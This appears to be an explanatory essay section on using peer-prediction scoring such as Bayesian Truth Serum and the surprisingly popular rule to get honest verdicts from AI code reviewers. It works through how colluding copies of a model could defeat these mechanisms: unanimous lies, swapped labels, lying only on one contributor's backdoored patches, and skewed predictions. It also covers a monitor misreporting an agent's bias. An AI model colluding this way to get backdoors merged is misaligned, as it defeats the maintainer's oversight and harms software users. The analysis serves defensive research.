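The maintainer could use predictions to decide which answer to believe, instead of using them in a reward. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017, picks the answer that is more common than the respondents predicted. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes projects that apply this kind of prediction to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

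In the earlier example, a majority vote calls every patch safe, because only 40% of reviewers notice a backdoor. But reviewers predict, on average, that only about 27% will say "unsafe", so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. On a clean patch, 10% say "unsafe" and the average prediction is about 23%, so the rule picks "safe". The rule gets both right because the minority that notices the backdoor also predicts that most reviewers will miss it.

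Language models don't seem to divide into experts and non-experts in this way. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu tested the idea on 871 code-review items with four models as voters. Every version of the truth serum, including the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. Liu attributes this partly to overlapping training data, which means the models' judgements aren't independent. The models also aren't strategic agents, and their stated confidence doesn't reflect a coherent set of beliefs.

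However, the truth serum's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 21% to 32% lower than that of majority voting. Liu explains that the adjustment that slightly reduced accuracy also made overconfident answers less confident. The maintainer could therefore take the verdict from a majority vote and use the truth serum to decide how confident to be in it, which matters if she merges only above a confidence threshold.

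Liu's results don't contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, who mainly tested whether a score could separate honest answers from deceptive ones and serve as a training reward. Liu tested whether the truth serum could choose better answers from models that hadn't been trained on it. Neither result shows how well the truth serum would work on code reviewers that are trying to get a backdoor merged.

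A larger test found that the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong more often than right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models four sets of yes/no questions, collecting 25 answers per question from each model. No voting rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other sets, this did about as well as chance.

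*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) presents a voting rule that doesn't assume models are independent. The rule estimates the correlations between models from their answers to many questions, without needing the right answers, and the paper proves that this has an advantage over majority voting. But a rule fitted to reviewers' behavior on ordinary patches can still fail on the one patch where they all lie.

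### When the respondents collude

An equilibrium protects the maintainer only against reviewers that deviate alone. If every reviewer instead says "safe" and predicts that 100% will, each gets an information score of ln(1/1) = 0 and a prediction score of 0. This is better than rewarding plain agreement, which would give a unanimous group the maximum score.

Scoring zero may not deter the colluders, though, because an honest group would also average zero under the truth serum with equal weights. If the colluders were honest, they would have a higher average information score, about 0.06 in the earlier example, but their prediction errors would cancel it out. The training method that Mytsyk and colleagues used can't correct them either, because it relies on differences between scores, and here there are none.

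A group can also lie in a way that preserves all the information. Suppose everyone swaps the labels and adjusts their predictions to match. The 40% who think the patch is unsafe now say "safe", and everyone predicts that 25% will say so. They still score 0.47, and the others still score −0.22. Any scoring rule that treats the two labels alike gives this group the same scores as an honest one.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score but has the same limit. One model generates answers, and several others, built on different base models, judge them. Judges score higher when their judgments are informative about each other's, and the paper proves that they converge on truthful behaviour. The method improved factual accuracy on several benchmarks without using known correct answers or extra training.

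The score uses a determinant. Suppose two reviewers both say "unsafe" on 40% of patches, both say "safe" on 40%, and disagree on 10% in each direction. The determinant is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If one reviewer always says "safe", the determinant is 0. If one swaps its labels, the determinant is −0.15, but this kind of mutual information ignores the sign, so the reviewer is just as informative as before.

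Swapping the labels on every patch wouldn't help a deceptive group for long, because the maintainer would soon notice good patches being rejected. A more dangerous group is honest about most patches but says "safe" whenever one particular contributor has hidden a backdoor. Its scores are normal on the other patches, and on the backdoored ones they look like the scores of honest reviewers who all found the patch easy to approve.

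### Why copies are poor witnesses

Independent reviewers can correct each other's mistakes. If each of five reviewers independently misses 20% of backdoors, a majority vote misses only about 6%. If they all miss the same backdoors, a majority vote still misses 20%.

Copies of one model are close to the second case. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer on only 2.9% of questions. Different models share errors too. On a set of mathematics problems, when several models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models random strings of characters, with no right answer, and made them choose A, B, C or D. The choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35, so shared knowledge can't be the only cause.

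Copies also have the same weights, so if one has a hidden aim, the others probably do too, and they can collude without communicating.

### Making collusion harder

The maintainer can use reviewers from different developers. This probably protects her better against shared aims than against shared mistakes, because an attacker who has tampered with one company's model would still have to tamper with the others. But the same planted web pages could enter several companies' training data. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium in a large, varied pool even if the respondents have different prior beliefs, though this theorem also covers only respondents that deviate alone.

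She can also mix in anchor questions about a few patches with known backdoors. These would show whether the group had swapped its labels, but not whether it lies selectively.

#### Reports about fellow agents

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes a way to score AI agents on what their reports imply about each other.

A designer asks each agent to report its type, which covers its aims, its abilities and its beliefs about the other agents. If agents of different types have different beliefs about the others, each report implies a prediction of what the others will report, which the designer can score.

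The worked example has two agents, each of type H or type L. Half the time both are H, and otherwise one is H and the other is L. An H agent therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is H, while an L agent is certain that the other is H. Under a quadratic score, an H agent expects 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L. An L agent expects 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H, so either type expects to lose 2/9 by lying.

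The designer then multiplies the scores until this loss exceeds anything an agent could gain by lying. The multiplier has to be at least the possible gain divided by the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. If the beliefs differ by 10 percentage points, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so a possible gain of 1 requires a multiplier of 50. If they differ by only one point, the multiplier has to be 5,000. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents can be this large because they needn't cost money.

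The designer must know what each type believes about the others, and the maintainer doesn't know this. The agents must also still respond to rewards. The worked example doesn't deal with collusion. Suppose two copies are either both tampered with or both sound, and each knows which. If tampered copies both report that they are sound, each has correctly predicted the other's report and earns the top score.

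Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that knows a stronger agent's bias and reports it to the designer. Suppose the agent has to choose a setting whose best value is between 0 and 1. The agent prefers a setting that is 0.3 too high, and the monitor prefers one that is 0.1 too high. If the monitor reports a bias of 0.3, the rewards cancel the bias and the agent picks the best setting. The monitor would rather report 0.2, because the agent would then choose the setting the monitor prefers.

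To prevent this, the designer also offers the agent a reward for choosing an extreme setting, such as 1.8. The reward is slightly too small for the agent to take it if the monitor reported the agent's bias correctly. But if the monitor falsely reports 0.2, the agent chooses 1.8 whenever the best setting is above 0.9. This raises the monitor's average loss to 0.056, from the 0.01 it would have had by being honest. The method works even if the designer knows only a limit on the monitor's bias. However, the monitor has to know the agent's bias, and the designer has to be able to offer a setting bad enough to deter lying. A software maintainer, for example, could hardly let an agent install a dangerous patch to punish a monitor's mistake.

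#### A trusted minority

A few trusted reviewers may not be able to outvote a colluding group. In a test by Qiu and colleagues with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two were. With a much smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, but results were mixed with three.

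The surprisingly popular rule doesn't reliably select an honest minority's answer either. Suppose that seven of ten reviewers are copies that want a backdoor merged, and the other three are honest and call the patch unsafe. If the copies predict that nobody will say "unsafe" and the honest reviewers predict 30%, the average prediction is 9%, which is below the actual share of 30%, so the rule picks "unsafe". But if the copies predict 50%, the average rises to 44% and the rule picks "safe". Predicting 50% instead of 30% lowers each copy's score by only 0.08.

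The maintainer could instead score the untrusted reviewers only against the trusted ones, so that agreeing with each other earns them nothing. How well this works depends on how well the trusted reviewers can detect backdoors. Suppose that half of the patches have backdoors, and that a trusted reviewer flags 50% of those and 5% of the clean ones. Qiu and colleagues' score rewards an answer for how well it predicts the trusted reviewer's answer. Under a score like that, an untrusted reviewer that knows about a backdoor scores on average 0.83 more for reporting it than for hiding it. If the trusted reviewer flags only 10% of backdoored patches, the advantage falls to 0.02. If it can't tell backdoored patches from clean ones, there is no advantage.

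Trusted reviewers can be more useful if they give evidence as well as votes. If one reviewer reports a working password, the maintainer can test it, even if the other nine call the patch safe.
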